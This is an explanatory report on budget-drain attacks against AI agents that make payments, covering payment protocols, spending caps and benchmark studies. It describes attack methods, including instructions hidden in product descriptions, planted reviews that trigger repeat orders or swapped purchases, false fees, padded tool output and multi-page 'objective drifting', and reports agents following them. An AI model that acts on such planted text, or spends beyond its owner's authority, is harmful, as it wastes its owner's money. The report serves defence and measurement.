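# Budget-drain attacks on AI agents that spend money, and the defences against them

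## How AI agents spend money and how a budget can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment function, to do it. Some agents can now order goods, buy data and rent computing services with the money of their owner, the person or firm they act for. To do this, an agent has to process text and images from people who want that money, and some of them design their content to influence the agent. A budget-drain attack is adversarial content that makes an agent spend more than its owner authorised, or waste the authorised amount on things the owner did not want.

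An owner's exposure depends first on how much of the spending decision they hand over to the agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only gives advice. At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that a person approved beforehand, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it transacts broadly within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. At level 3 it runs a whole portfolio or operation, and nobody reviews individual payments. Budget-drain attacks are mainly a problem at levels 2 and 3, where no person sees a payment before it goes out.

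### One purchase from start to finish

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) asked a working shopping agent to find a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use. Their agent stopped several times for the user's approval. Without those stops, and with a $100 limit, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The owner types the instruction. Software around the model puts it into the prompt, next to the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. Nobody from outside has contributed anything yet.
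2. The model writes a search query, and a search engine or a merchant's own agent sends back candidates. The first outside text comes in here: titles, snippets, short descriptions.
3. The agent opens some of the pages. It takes in full descriptions, customer reviews and, if the model can process pictures, product photographs or screenshots of the whole page. The merchant wrote most of this, but almost anyone can write a review.
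4. A seller quotes a final price with tax and shipping, and gives the account or address to pay. The quote is outside text too, and it need not match the listing.
5. The model picks a pair. Nothing new arrives, but everything from steps 2 to 4 is still in the prompt while the model compares.
6. The model issues a payment request, a short structured message with a payee and an amount. If the system has a payment gate, meaning a component outside the model that approves or refuses each request, it acts now.
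7. A card network, bank or blockchain settles the payment, which is to say that the money moves. The seller returns a receipt and sends the shoes. The receipt goes back into the prompt as well, and a dishonest seller can put a further demand for payment in it.

Outsiders get to write to the agent at four of these seven steps, one of them after the money has gone. Until step 6 everything is only text, which costs the owner nothing except the fee for processing it. (That fee turns out to matter.)

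### Why planted text works

Step 5 is risky mainly because the model cannot reliably separate the owner's words from everyone else's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the problem to one in databases. Attackers used to slip database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database its commands and values separately so that it never runs a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

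In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a listing or an email, instead of typing them to the agent as its user.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping outside text in delimiters, labelling it as tool output and warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these measures as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives evidence on why the labels fail. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role (user, tool, the model's own reasoning and so on) the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical across roles except for the label around them, so the classifiers could learn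 only the effect of the label. In a test on a short conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent on the reasoning role with correct labels and 83 percent with no labels. The same passages still scored 85 percent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, because the model assigned the role by the style of the text.

That was a case study on one small open model, though Ye and colleagues report similar results on other models. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a secret file. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles, and 70 percent when they measured the most. An attacker can use the same method to make an agent spend money. The model receives the attacker's text as tool output and acts on it as if the owner had typed it.

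In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections mostly failed, with success rates of 0 to 2 percent on every model but one, where they succeeded 26 percent of the time. They suspect that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but still do not track where text came from. If so, an injection with unfamiliar wording is more likely to work.

Some attacks on a budget involve no prompt injection. For example, a seller can quote an agent twice the listed price without giving it any instructions. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud against paying agents, starts from the premise that an operator who checks only whether someone attacked the agent will not find out whether someone extracted value improperly.

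### Payment routes

The most familiar way for an agent to pay is with a card that its owner has stored with a shop or a payment service. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, from March 2026, lists Visa, Mastercard and Google among the large providers that let agents buy on a user's behalf. In the same article, Jordan Mauriello, technology chief of the IT firm SHI, worries less about clever attacks than about poorly managed permissions, because people widen an agent's access to solve one problem and forget to narrow it again.

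An agent can also have its own wallet. Mao and colleagues use the term broadly, for a blockchain wallet, an account with stored value, or a payment credential that the owner delegates. Unless it refills automatically, a prepaid wallet is already a crude spending limit, because the agent cannot spend more than the balance.

x402 is a protocol by which software pays for individual web requests. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025 and built it on a long-dormant web status code, 402, "Payment Required". Coinbase's *How it works* gives the sequence. The agent requests a resource and the server answers with a quote, which contains, according to Cloudflare's *x402*, the price, the accepted token, the network and the merchant's address. The agent's wallet signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached. A facilitator, a go-between that works for the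 seller, verifies the payment. The server then does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment and returns the resource with a confirmation. A seller can charge a fixed price, or have the buyer authorise a maximum and take only what the job used.

Base's *x402 payments* advertises that any agent with a funded wallet can pay through x402 with no human approval and no earlier relationship with the seller. This is convenient but also risky. *Agentic Commerce Bench* points out that nobody can reverse a payment on rails like these once it has settled, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts x402's total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, nearly all in the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC, though monthly volume had fallen since a peak in late 2025.

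AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in 2025, deals more with proving permission than with moving money. It centres on the mandate, a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. Version 0.1, which Debi and colleagues tested, has three types of mandate. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate fixes the items and price, and a payment mandate authorises the transfer. Version 0.2, of April 2026, rearranged them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the parties that handle the money. Each has an open form, which holds the user's constraints before any cart exists, and a closed form, which authorises one finished checkout. The open forms roughly replace the intent mandate.

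*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) traces an AP2 purchase made while the user is absent. The user first approves the open mandates on a trusted screen that no language model may operate, then leaves. Later the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The agent fills in closed mandates to match the cart and signs them with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's constraints, and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the amount. Then the payment goes through and receipts come back. The signatures protect the terms of the sale but not the agent's reading and choosing that produced them. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test and had to build one, so there is little evidence yet of how it holds up in live use.

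### The cap and where it sits

A cap is the most an agent may spend per payment, per task or per period. One type of cap cannot replace another. For example, an agent whose only cap is $20 per payment can still make fifty payments of $20.

A spending cap can be set in the prompt, in the agent's code or with the payment provider. This report calls a cap in the prompt, such as the shoe buyer's "no more than $100", an instructed limit. The model processes it in the same pass as the merchant's text. In the agent's code, a developer can put a check around the payment function that adds up past payments and refuses any new one that would exceed the cap. With a payment provider, under AP2, the open payment mandate can include a budget, and the credential provider must reject a payment that breaks it. A cap that code or a provider enforces outside the model is a hard limit, because it holds regardless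 of the model's output.

A spending cap may cover only part of what a task costs. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested 12 models on small purchases of data and answers to financial questions, with real payments over x402. (Their company operates the gateway through which the models ran.) They define the cost of a task as the data charges plus the price of every token the model processed or produced, but the task's budget covers only the data charges. On the research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on running the model, so the cap applied to about 0.3 percent of what the owner paid. Even for GPT-6 Luna, the model with the lowest share of running costs, data made up less than half of the total.

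### Three ways to lose money

Overspend is the amount by which total spending exceeds the cap. Suppose the owner of the shoe agent sets a cap of $100. The agent pays $80 for the shoes, then receives a demand for a $35 "clearance fee" and pays that too. The total is $115, so the overspend is $15.

An agent can waste money without exceeding its cap, by buying something its owner did not want or by paying too much. Chen and colleagues report a case in which two agents each had a budget of $0.024 and had made twelve purchases at $0.001 when a simulated seller asked to be paid again for a company filing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the extra $0.001, finished at $0.013, and failed the task for paying twice. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought it from another seller for $0.010, finished at $0.022, and passed. The grading is debatable, since the agent that failed spent less, but the case shows that comparing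 total spending with the cap would not have revealed the bad payment.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection (2026)* describes a worse version of this attack, against an email agent that may send only one message per run. An injected command uses up that allowance, and the software then blocks the message the owner wanted to send. The allowance limits how many actions the agent takes but not which ones, just as a spending cap limits how much the agent spends but not what it spends the money on.

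In the remaining case, the agent need not buy anything. Most owners pay for the model by the token, and often for tools by the call, so an attacker can run up the bill for operating the agent, which is called denial of wallet. In *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool returned plausible but padded results. The agent's software kept those results in the conversation, and the provider billed for them again at every later step. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless one ($0.025). A budget for the whole session limits the bill, but the attack can still use up that budget and leave the job unfinished.

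### Who attacks, and with what

Attackers differ mostly in which piece of the agent's reading they control.

- A merchant controls a listing: its title, description and photographs. The gain is a sale that a fair comparison would have given to somebody else. The merchant in the experiment by Debi and colleagues had the product description and nothing more, no access to signatures, credentials or payment systems.
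- A seller controls the quote, and so the price, the payee and any fees that turn up late. The gain is the difference between what the goods should cost and what the agent pays, or a second payment for the same thing.
- The author of a web page, or of a review on someone else's page, may have no shop at all. This attacker profits if the agent sends money to an address on the page or follows a link to a seller who pays commission.
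- The sender of a message, whether an email to the owner or a note from another company's agent, can pass off a false invoice as a real one or claim the owner's authority for a payment.
- Whoever runs a tool, or has broken into it, controls what it returns. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with this power only, no passwords and no access to the owner's machine. An operator who charges by the call earns more from every extra call. Aviv and colleagues add that when shopper and merchant rely on the same tool server, one compromised server can influence both sides of a sale.

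One person can hold several of these positions, and a merchant who also runs the price-lookup tool is in a strong one.

Some attackers, perhaps competitors, take no money and only want the owner to lose it. *Bounded Autonomy (2026)* models an adversary that tries to push the agent's token consumption above what the task needs. The attack can succeed even if the agent finishes the job correctly, because the excess cost is itself the harm. The victim can't find the attacker by tracing the payments, since they went to an honest model provider at the usual rates. The bill may not even look like the result of an attack. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets in production. A retry loop at a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices, and the party that deployed the agent pays. Khan picked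 the cases because they were overruns, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that an owner with a surprising bill will have trouble telling sabotage from a bug.

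## Agents whose only spending limit is an instruction

The easiest way to limit an agent's spending is to write the limit into its prompt. The model processes this limit together with the seller's text, so the limit makes an expensive payment request less likely but doesn't block one. If the cap is $100 and the model requests a payment that takes the total to $115, the payment software sends the money because it has no record of the cap.

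*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of agents that probe computer systems for security holes, discusses prompt rules that tell such an agent which systems it may touch. It argues that a rule in the prompt affects what the model tends to write but does not filter what the software executes. The chance of a violation is therefore at least the chance that the model writes a forbidden command, which is at least the success rate of prompt injection against the model. The same reasoning applies to payments above a cap set only in the prompt. An attacker's text can get past the cap without contradicting it, by giving the model a reason why some payment does not count towards it.

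*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a stated cap against an enforced one, though it had no attacker and counted tokens instead of money. A coding agent tried to repair faulty programs in 136 tasks, with four runs of each. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, the agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget. With no budget, it used 10,088. When software enforced the same cap and the prompt did not mention it, average use fell to 630 tokens. The enforced cap also reduced the share of programs repaired from 73.5 to 53.5 percent.

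This test probably understates how well a limit set by instruction can work, because the agent had no running count of its tokens and used a fairly small open model. An agent that buys things can at least see prices.

### The sums behind a purchase

The amount charged often differs from the price on the product page, because checkout adds tax, shipping and service fees and subtracts coupons. The order of these steps changes the total. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a shopping-agent test from the Chinese retailer JD.com, subtracts fixed-amount coupons first, then applies percentage discounts, and adds delivery last.

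In their example, the goods cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120 yuan, and another takes 10 percent off. The 20-yuan coupon applies first, bringing the price to 130 yuan, and the 10 percent coupon then brings it to 117. Delivery adds 5 yuan, for a total of 122. If the cap is 120 yuan, an agent that mistakenly applies the percentage first calculates 135, then 115, then 120 with delivery, and places an order that exceeds the cap by 2 yuan.

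Fixing the order is also hard, because removing an item can save less than its price. If the agent removes an item worth 35 yuan, the goods come to 115 and the first coupon no longer applies, so the bill falls by only 13.50 yuan, to 108.50. Some of the takeout shops in the benchmark also waive delivery above a certain subtotal, so removing an item can add a delivery fee.

A cap on a whole task or month adds another difficulty, because before each payment the model has to find every earlier payment in the conversation, add them up with their fees and subtract any refunds. Payments from an earlier session may not be in the prompt at all. A calculator helps only if the model calls it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B called the calculator 4.21 times per task with extended reasoning off and 1.19 times with extended reasoning on. With reasoning on, it also made more calculation errors,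 and the share of its orders that met the budget fell from 74.6 to 63.2 percent.

### Measuring overspending and attacks

Suppose a researcher gives the shoe-buying agent a cap *B* and records the total *C* it spends in each run. Four measures cover most of what an owner wants to know.

- The share of runs over the cap is the number of runs in which *C* > *B*, divided by the number of all runs.
- The relative excess is (*C* − *B*) / *B*, averaged over the runs that went over the cap and no others.
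- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches a stated goal, here the payment of a false $35 "clearance fee".
- Task success without an attack is the share of clean runs in which the owner gets what they asked for within the cap.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) formally defines three of these measures for budgets of tokens, steps and tool calls. For the first, it reports the share of runs that stay within budget, which it calls compliance, rather than the share that exceed it.

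The table gives made-up results for 100 clean runs and 100 attacked runs with a cap of $100.

| Outcome | Total paid | Clean runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shoes, no false fee | $100 or less | 90 | 52 |
| Wrong shoes, no false fee | $100 or less | 4 | 3 |
| Right shoes, shipping overlooked | $110 | 6 | 5 |
| Shoes for $80, then the false fee | $115 | 0 | 25 |
| Shoes for $60, then the false fee | $95 | 0 | 15 |

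Six percent of the clean runs went over the cap, each by 10 percent of the cap, and task success was 90 percent. Thirty percent of the attacked runs went over. Twenty-five of those exceeded the cap by 15 percent and five by 10 percent, an average of about 14 percent. The attack success rate was 40 percent.

The attack success rate is higher than the share of runs over the cap because in 15 runs the agent paid the fee but still finished at $95, under the cap. Across all 100 attacked runs, the attacker collected an average of $14 per run, while the excess over the cap averaged only $4.25. Measuring only overspend would therefore miss most of the loss. Attackers who know the cap can also aim just below it. *Green SARC* (2026) includes such an attack in what it calls a toy study of a cost gate, with prompts sized to exactly one token under the limit.

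### Comparing attacked runs with clean ones

The agent went over the cap in 30 percent of the attacked runs, but the attack accounts for only about 24 percentage points of that. The rest is the rate at which the agent also went over the cap in the clean runs, because it sometimes overlooks shipping even when no one attacks it.

Real baselines can be far worse than 6 percent. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro went over budget on 99 percent of a set of easy questions with no attacker present. An attack study on those questions could report that nearly every attacked run overspent, even if the attack had no effect.

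The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with security because it does very little. An agent that never buys anything has an attack success rate of zero. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection and data leaks, deals with this by pairing every attacked task with a clean version, which keeps the trusted instruction and the permitted content and removes only the unauthorised part. A defence that refuses everything then fails visibly on the clean tasks. (The attacks in the benchmark are simple ones. Attackers who adapt over several turns are outside its scope.)

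A run without the attacker's text may not be a fair control, because any extra text can change what an agent does. Nabi and colleagues added a neutral sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that its task was one item in a batch of evaluations. Under the same enforced cap, the repair rate rose from 53.5 to 60.7 percent, a larger difference than any they found from telling the agent about its budget. A careful attack study would therefore include a control with harmless text of about the same length in place of the attack text. It would also repeat each task several times, since the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

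### How well agents keep to a budget when nobody attacks

The largest baseline study with budgets set in money is by Li and colleagues. They wrote 291 shopping tasks, each with five or six coupons and a budget in yuan, and tested 11 models with extended reasoning on and off. The agents searched a frozen catalogue of real products and proposed a basket, but bought nothing. To pass a task, an agent had to choose suitable goods, use the best valid combination of coupons, meet the budget, and explain the order clearly with correct figures. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, passed 61.2 percent of the tasks.

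That figure understates how well the agents controlled spending, because a badly presented answer also counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning passed only 11.3 percent of tasks but met the budget in 82.5 percent. When a request set a plain upper limit, which is the more useful case here, 85 percent of answers across all 22 configurations stayed within that limit.

So up to 15 percent of answers broke a simple cap, and the caps were not especially tight. Li and colleagues set each one by taking the lowest price of a basket they knew to be possible, adding 15 percent or 5 yuan, whichever was more, and rounding up. When the request gave a budget of "around" some amount, only 49 percent of answers landed in the accepted range, but 36 percent came in below it. A general "budget compliance" score therefore can't be read as a rate of overspending, because it also counts spending too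 little as a failure.

Reasoning made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 86.3 percent of tasks with reasoning and 61.9 percent without it. An earlier test, *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), gave agents coupon-and-budget tasks with products from the online shop Lazada. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.4 percent of these tasks and o3-mini on 31.6 percent. Agents in that test also had to match a target product's features, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

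#### Whether a different budget changes what the agent does

An agent that stays under a spending cap might have spent just as little without one. Wu and colleagues tested whether the cap affected spending by changing the budget and keeping the task the same. Their prices are in abstract units: 18 for a simple local search, 70 for a web search, 260 for a deep-research tool and 520 for asking a person.

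On 115 questions, the agent needed deep research to find the answer, and the full path to it cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 attempted these questions with a budget of 202 units, which was too small, and then with budgets of 370 and 644, which were sufficient. It used deep research on none of the questions at 202 units, one at 370 and three at 644. In most runs it called no tools.

On 72 easy questions, the agents did spend more when given a larger budget, although a cheap search was enough. With budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units, an agent running on Claude Sonnet spent 122, 161 and 191 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 116, 191 and 248. On average, both exceeded the smallest budget. At the largest, Gemini bought unnecessary deep research on 19.4 percent of the questions. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once per budget, so small differences between models mean little. Still, an owner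 who raises a cap as a precaution may lead the agent to waste more, even without an attacker.

#### Training an agent to respect its budget

A model that ignores a stated budget might learn to follow it. In work published in October 2026, Lamb and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on simulated app tasks and a grid-world game. At every turn the prompt gave the total budget and the amount left, so the models didn't have to keep a running total themselves. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model still kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. With a budget of 36 steps, it solved 37 percent of the app tasks within budget, and the smaller model solved 19 percent.

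The researchers then compared eleven ways of rewarding the models. Models rewarded only for task success still complied poorly with their budgets. Penalising overspending improved compliance considerably, including with budgets the models had not seen in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

The severity of the penalty affected both compliance and success. One scheme gave a run over budget a reward of zero, the same as a failure. Another gave it −1, so failing within budget scored higher than succeeding over budget. The harsher scheme generally produced the best compliance of any method, but its success rate was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder scheme. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the model becomes hesitant near the limit.

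No method produced perfect compliance at every budget. Training made overspending rarer, but the models were small and nobody tried to deceive them. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if an attacker planted text in the prompt, because the trained behaviour depends on that same prompt.

#### Forecasting what a task will cost

An agent with a spending cap in its prompt and no conflicting instruction can still run into trouble because it misjudges what the rest of the job will cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecasting with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repair and a simulated warehouse.

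In the experiment, each agent first finished its task with no budget constraint, and its usage was recorded. The same model was then shown the record up to each turn and asked how much more it would need. It had to give a range or declare the task impossible. The experiment therefore measures forecasting, not whether an agent obeys a cap.

Skill at the task was only weakly related to skill at forecasting. In the search task, Opus had the highest success rate, 75.8 percent, but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 71.1 percent, and its ranges contained the true figure 36.5 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they give that figure for three different pairs of measures in different parts of the paper, so the individual rankings are better evidence than the coefficient.

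In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. A buying agent with this bias will spend most of its budget before the shortage becomes apparent, and will then have to either overspend or leave the job unfinished.

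Only the warehouse involved dollars, along with weeks and storage space. A straight-line projection from spending so far often predicted the warehouse's cumulative cost as accurately as the model did. Ordinary software can make that projection, and a product description can't change the result.

#### Money, tokens and steps

| Study | What the budget counts | Is it money? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Final price in yuan, after coupons and delivery | Yes, simulated |
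| Wang and colleagues | Total price of the chosen products | Yes, simulated |
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens or turns; dollars, weeks and storage in the warehouse | In one environment of four, simulated |
| Wu and colleagues | Abstract price units for tools | No |
| Lamb and colleagues | Tokens, tool calls or steps | No |
| Nabi and colleagues | Tokens | No |

None of these agents could lose real money, unlike those that Chen and colleagues tested over x402. Results for steps and tokens also don't convert directly into results for money, because one step can cost almost nothing or as much as the whole spending cap. Khan found that runs in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, spent between 118 and 881 percent of a small cap when the only limit enforced was 20 steps.

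### Attacks with and without an enforced limit

An experiment could settle how much a hard limit helps by attacking the same agent on the same purchases, once with the cap only in the prompt and once with software enforcing it. A short search found no such experiment with a language-model agent and a money cap, though one may exist. For now, the comparison has to be drawn from separate studies, two of which come fairly close to this experiment.

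*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy access to online services, and compares it with and without a spending policy. Over the same scenarios, the policy reduced total spending from $550 to $400 and raised the number of blocked requests from 40 to 70. The scenarios were types of payment request, such as ordinary purchases, overspending, replayed payments and expired tokens, and none involved text planted for a model to read. The results therefore support the claim that the policy works, but provide little evidence about an agent that someone has deceived.

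*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) does test planted text, but it caps the agent's turns rather than its spending. Injections succeeded 12 or 13 times whether the agent was allowed three, five or seven turns. That would make sense if a single harmful action needs only one turn. A tighter cap leaves the model just as easy to deceive, and can only restrict what happens afterwards. The choice of model made much more difference than the cap, with no successes against Claude Haiku and between 5 and 15 against GPT-4o-mini, depending on the wording of the attack.

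Multiplying figures from these studies, such as an injection rate from one and a blocking rate from another, would be wrong because the models, tasks and units differ. The made-up shoe purchases show what to look for in a proper experiment. A hard limit of $100 on the whole task would refuse the false fee in the 25 runs that ended at $115 and allow it in the 15 that ended at $95. The share of runs over the cap would fall from 30 percent to zero, but this result is uninformative because the limit guarantees it. The attack success rate would fall from 40 to 15 percent, unless the attacker responded by asking for $20.

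## Product listings and images that steer an agent to costlier purchases

A seller can profit by steering the shoe-buying agent to a more expensive pair even if the agent has a hard limit of $100. If a suitable pair costs $60 and the agent buys a $95 pair that is no better, the owner loses $35. The most an owner can lose this way on a single purchase is the limit minus the price of the cheapest suitable product, so a higher limit increases the possible loss.

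A seller can steer an agent's choice by hiding an instruction in a product description, planting false reviews, repeating a sales message across several pages or altering a product photograph. Researchers have tested all of these methods. Most of their experiments count how often the agent chose the attacker's product, regardless of price, so they rarely show how much money the owner loses.

### Instructions hidden in a product description

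Debi and colleagues tried the simplest version of this attack on their AP2 agent that shopped for outdoor basketball shoes, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added an instruction to one product's description telling the model to rank that product first.

The experiment had ten trials with the hidden instruction and ten without it. The agent never ranked an irrelevant product first without the instruction, but it ranked the attacker's product first in all ten trials with it. In six of these, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the instruction contributed. In one trial, the agent's output included pieces of the hidden instruction.

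The experiment shows that a merchant can steer the agent, but not that the agent overspends, because the task had no price cap and the researchers did not measure whether the promoted shoes cost more than the others. Ten trials is also a small sample, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent (the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The study covers only one shopping task and one model.

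An attack counted as successful if the product got a top ranking, whether or not a sale followed. In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues built, the user must approve the cart before paying and might notice the wrong brand. The user can't make this check if an agent buys while they are away.

AP2's signatures did not catch the substitution, because nobody had altered a signed order and every mandate remained valid. Software outside the model would have to compare the chosen product with the user's original request to catch it.

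### False reviews and what the owner has already allowed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, ran a much larger test using StakeBench, a benchmark for attacks on agents in a working imitation of an online shop. In the main tests of indirect prompt injection, the attacker could write only the reviews, star ratings and product details that ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

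The attack success rate ranged from 41.67 to 68.59 percent across the four combinations. These averages cover many kinds of harm, including leaked addresses and cancelled orders, but two kinds matter most for a budget. In an induced purchase, a planted review recommends a different product, and the attack succeeds if the agent buys it. In order inflation, a planted review gives a false reason to order the same product several times, such as that the shop is dropping single-item orders. StakeBench has two versions of each, with 36 runs per version per combination.

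| Agent and model | All indirect injections | Induced purchase (two versions) | Order inflation (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 83.33%, 88.89% | 0%, 0% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 63.89%, 75.00% | 75.00%, 36.11% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 100%, 88.89% | 0%, 66.67% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 63.89%, 52.78% | 41.67%, 13.89% |

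The agents running on GPT-5 bought the attacker's product more often than those running on Gemini. Yet GPT-5 was usually better at refusing requests that had little to do with the shopping task. Neither GPT-5 agent ever posted the user's personal details in a public review, for instance, and NanoBrowser with GPT-5 never placed the extra orders. (BrowserUse with GPT-5 did place them in two thirds of the runs of one version, so the pattern has exceptions.)

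A likely reason is that the owner had already allowed most of what the attacker wanted. In at least one version of the induced purchase, the user's prompt allowed the agent to buy a different item if the reviews recommended one, so an agent that followed the planted review was within its instructions. StakeBench counts the user's task as completed in such a run, and an owner who checked only whether the task was finished would find nothing wrong.

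#### Giving the agent less discretion

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the user's prompt. The full prompt permitted the agent to complete a purchase with the details stored in the account and described an urgent situation. The induced purchase succeeded in 77.78 percent of runs with the full prompt, 65.97 percent without the permission, and 61.11 percent without the description of the situation. The researchers conclude that the attack depends partly on the agent's discretion, and that the more a user leaves to the agent's judgement, the more an attacker can achieve without asking it to break any rule.

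A less encouraging explanation is that the narrower instructions may have made the agents more likely to give up, which at least avoids spending the owner's money, but no better at ignoring a false review. The rate at which agents failed the user's task was 11.11 percent with the full prompt, 22.22 percent without the permission and 29.86 percent without the situation, so it rose about as much as attack success fell. If few runs counted as both a failure and a successful attack, the agents bought the right product in roughly 11, 12 and 9 percent of runs, respectively.

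Another test gives clearer evidence for the role of permission. The researchers used the same type of attack but changed what the planted text promoted.

| What the planted text asked for | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product in the category the user wanted | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| A product in another category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.56% | 27.78% |

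A dishonest seller of expensive headphones, for example, mostly wants to reach people shopping for headphones, and their agents are the easiest for it to steer.

#### Why a more capable agent may be easier to steer

In one experiment, BrowserUse bought the attacker's product in 97.2 percent of runs when it started at the planted review, but in 70.8 percent when it started from the shop's homepage. After inspecting the runs, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that went wrong before reaching the review. They therefore treat the attack's success rates as a lower bound for more capable agents. That seems right for a model that is better at navigating websites but equally easy to deceive, though it would not hold for a newer model that had also learned to doubt reviews.

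Some agents compare a review with other information on the page. In a test with a planted review written to get the item cancelled, GPT-5 complied in 55.56 percent of runs when the star rating matched the negative text and in 19.44 percent when the rating contradicted it. Gemini complied in 86.11 percent of runs either way. GPT-5's lower compliance when the rating contradicts the text offers little protection in practice, because whoever writes a review also chooses its rating.

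GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, including in its own runs. Human reviewers checked a random half of the attacked runs and agreed with GPT-5 on attack success 90.66 percent of the time, so the broad differences are probably sound. The results do not measure how much money was lost, because success depends on which product the agent bought, and the attacker's product need not be more expensive.

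### Persuasion spread over several pages

A seller can also spread an attack across many short passages. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call objective drifting, in which the attacker places such passages in search results and product descriptions. The agent reads them one after another as it browses, and they stay in its prompt. Each may look like ordinary advertising, but together they can change what the agent treats as its goal.

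The agent had standing instructions to choose cheaper products that met the user's requirements. Some of the planted passages praised quality or a brand. Others cited a company purchasing policy, claimed that the user's preferences had changed, or reframed the task as finding the best product. One language model planned the attack, another wrote the passages and revised them based on the agent's behaviour, and a judge model decided whether the agent's goal had changed.

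In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying men's T-shirt in a particular colour and size for less than $70. Without the attack, the agent saw prices from $13.71 to $59.99 and bought the $13.71 shirt. In the attacked run, the search results contained three planted passages and the page of a more expensive shirt contained four. The agent bought that shirt for $49.99.

The owner paid $49.99, about 3.6 times the original shirt's price of $13.71. The extra $36.28 was wasted, but the purchase was still $20.01 under the $70 cap. The cap allowed a loss of up to $56.29, and the attack caused almost two thirds of that.

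AgentLAB also gives each purchase a frugality score, which fell from 1.0 to 0.22 in this example. The numbers fit a scale on which the cheapest price the agent saw scores 1 and the most expensive scores 0:

(59.99 − 49.99) / (59.99 − 13.71) = 0.22

This kind of score is more useful than a check against the cap because it changes whenever the agent pays more than it had to. But using it means assuming that every product on the list would have satisfied the user.

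The success rates differed enormously between models.

| Model | Success rate of objective drifting |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% |
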